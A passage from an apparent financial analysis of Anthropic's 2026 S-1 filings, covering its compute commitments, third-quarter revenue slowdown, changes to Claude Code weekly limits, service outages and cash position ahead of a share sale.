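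*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculated the $441 billion in a similar way. The public filing listed seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Its firm commitments under its main contracts had therefore risen by about $27 billion between the two versions, much less than comparing $518 billion with $630 billion would suggest. A good part of the difference came from xAI's owner, SpaceX, whose deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

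The $269 billion follows from Kahn's figures. He puts the commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion or more, and subtracting SpaceX's $120.5 billion leaves $269.4 billion for the three cloud companies. A week later Anthropic raised its commitment to Google by $6.8 billion, which explains why a later report gave $276 billion for the same three.

The October filing left the overall total blank, so commentators added up the amounts themselves. Parekh and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both put it at about $800 billion. The total Anthropic supplied in November was about $95 billion higher, partly because it includes agreements signed after 30 September and partly because it is a more complete count.

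According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, and Anthropic expects nearly half of the spending to fall before the end of 2030.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September for computing capacity it has already ordered, about three times what it would spend on compute in a year at the spring 2026 rate. Capacity won't necessarily triple, since some payments may come before the chips are running, but the comparison suggests a large increase. The payments also slightly exceed a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing quickly to cover them.

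### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic told investors on 14 October that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. The final figure was $16.96 billion. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

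Growth of 47% is about the same as in the last quarter of 2025, when few people spoke of a slowdown. Growth in the first half of 2026 was unusually fast, and Anthropic had warned that it would slow as the company got larger. A return to a lower rate is therefore unsurprising, but this doesn't explain why growth slowed when it did or why it slowed so abruptly.

A shortage of capacity could have held revenue back. In July, Anthropic said that demand for Fable 5 had far exceeded its expectations, and it kept the model out of the Pro plan's flat price. It then bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute during the quarter, which suggests that it had little spare capacity. But some of that compute may have gone to training, and whatever Anthropic bought for customers would have eased the shortage.

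Anthropic's falling prices are hard to explain if a lack of servers was the main limit on sales, because a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to charge less. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Some of the cuts may be consistent with a shortage, since new models may need less computing for the same work and Anthropic may have agreed to some of the discounts months earlier.

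The lower prices account for little of the slowdown. Without the $600 million reduction, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices may also have encouraged people to use Claude more, which would make their net effect even smaller.

Customers could also have cut their AI bills by using Claude less. Anthropic is exposed to this because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Kahn notes that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, so a cutback by one large customer could have noticeably reduced quarterly revenue.

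The customer figures show no general fall in spending by 30 September, but they cover a whole year and could miss a recent cut. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning roughly that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past twelve months, up from 950 a year before. Customers who increased their spending tenfold by June and then cut it by a tenth would still show a ninefold increase in September.

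Some customers seem to have cared more about cost. Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they promise to spend a minimum amount over several years, which makes its income more predictable. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, less than one quarter's revenue at the time. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) raises the more serious possibility that demand for Claude Code and the other products is close to saturation. A single quarter can't settle this. In a saturated market, the number of large customers should eventually stop growing, which had not happened by the end of September.

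Mowshowitz blames competition. He writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI during the quarter because people disliked several versions of Opus, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data caused problems, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The price cuts fit his explanation well, since companies usually lower prices when customers have good alternatives. But he bases his account of the models on his own and other users' impressions, and neither he nor Anthropic shows how much business moved to OpenAI.

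A shortage of compute can also drive customers to competitors. After July, Pro subscribers had to pay extra to use Anthropic's best model, which the company had restricted partly because it was short of compute. If a subscriber moved to OpenAI as a result, the lost sale would not appear in records of outages or overload errors.

Competition is therefore the most likely main cause of the sharp drop in growth, with limited capacity also contributing by restricting access to the best models. There is less evidence that customers in general were cutting their spending. Without monthly figures for tokens used and customers lost, outsiders can't measure how much each cause contributed.

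### The September change in weekly limits

Individual subscribers bring in much less revenue than business customers, but usage limits affect them most. On 13 May, Anthropic had temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. On 14 September it set them permanently at 25% above the original level.

Suppose that the original allowance was 100 units a week. The temporary increase raised it to 150, and the permanent level is 125:

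125 / 100 = 1.25

125 / 150 ≈ 0.83

Subscribers' limits in September were 25% higher than in April but 17% lower than in June. People who subscribed during the increase had never had the lower April limits.

The effect depended on how much someone used. A programmer who needed 90 units a week would not have noticed any of the changes. One who needed 140, spread evenly over five working days, could finish the week in June but would run out around the middle of Friday under the September limit, and on Thursday afternoon under the original limit.

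The permanent increase suggests that Anthropic expected to have enough capacity to support higher weekly use beyond a promotion. The evidence is only indirect, because weekly limits do little about shortages at peak hours and competition with OpenAI also gave Anthropic a reason to raise the limits.

Anthropic also faced a lawsuit in September over the amount of usage it had advertised. Advertising usage in percentages makes such disputes more likely, because a customer offered "25% more" knows how the allowance has changed but not how much work it covers. The same allowance can last a week or a day, depending on the length of the context and the number of agents.

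### Outages since August

Claude continued to have outages after Anthropic bought more capacity. Incidents occurred on 16, 20 and 24 August, 22 and 29 September and 13 November, among other dates.

Anthropic's *Claude Status* reported at 00:57 UTC on 22 September that the company was investigating errors in Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Twenty minutes later, the company had identified the cause but didn't name it. By 01:35, requests to the Fable and Mythos models were succeeding at their normal rate, while Opus 5 was still returning errors.

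The timing makes a surge in demand a less likely cause. It was early evening in San Francisco and the middle of the night in Europe, well outside the weekday hours in which Anthropic had tightened its limits in spring. Several models also failed together. Each model has its own capacity, so this suggests a fault in something they share, such as the system that distributes requests. That is a simpler explanation than demand rising for all of them at once or one overloaded model drawing servers away from the others, though either could have happened.

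This September incident looks much like those of January. The median January incident lasted 53 minutes. In September, two groups of models recovered within 38 minutes of the first notice, while a third took longer. Anthropic's notices were as terse as in January, but this time it reported the recovery of different models separately, which gives customers a better idea of whether they can switch to another model.

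Incident counts are a poor way to compare the two periods because Anthropic had more models in service by autumn, and each of them can fail. If each model is unavailable 1% of the time and failures are independent, at least one model is down 2.0% of the time with two models in service and 5.9% of the time with six. The status page would show an outage for nearly three times as long, although a customer who uses only one model would have the same service as before.

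The count also depends on how a company reports faults. It can publish a fault that affects five models as one incident or as five, and it can start reporting brief errors it used to ignore. A fair comparison would use the share of requests that failed, weighted by how many people were using each model, but Anthropic's incident notices don't include these figures.

The notices about the September incident don't give its cause, so it can't be used to tell whether the servers were still close to full. More chips might not have prevented it. In January, Anthropic attributed its longest outage to a software deployment and only one incident directly to too little compute. Anthropic is also adding chips and models quickly, which gives it many more opportunities to make mistakes when deploying software.

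### The position in December

Anthropic had more compute at the start of December than in January, but it was paying heavily to get it quickly. The dedicated data centres that were expected to replace its short-term compute were only gradually becoming available. In late October, Mowshowitz thought that even $800 billion of commitments would not be enough.

The planned share sale would help Anthropic pay its suppliers and landlords. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56–63 billion before fees, somewhat less than the $69.8 billion the company owed suppliers and landlords over twelve months. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could cover the payments for some time even if revenue stopped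 growing.

In the spring, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. By December it had ordered so much capacity that it was at risk if demand stopped rising quickly. Its customers could still run into errors, usage limits and extra charges for its best models.
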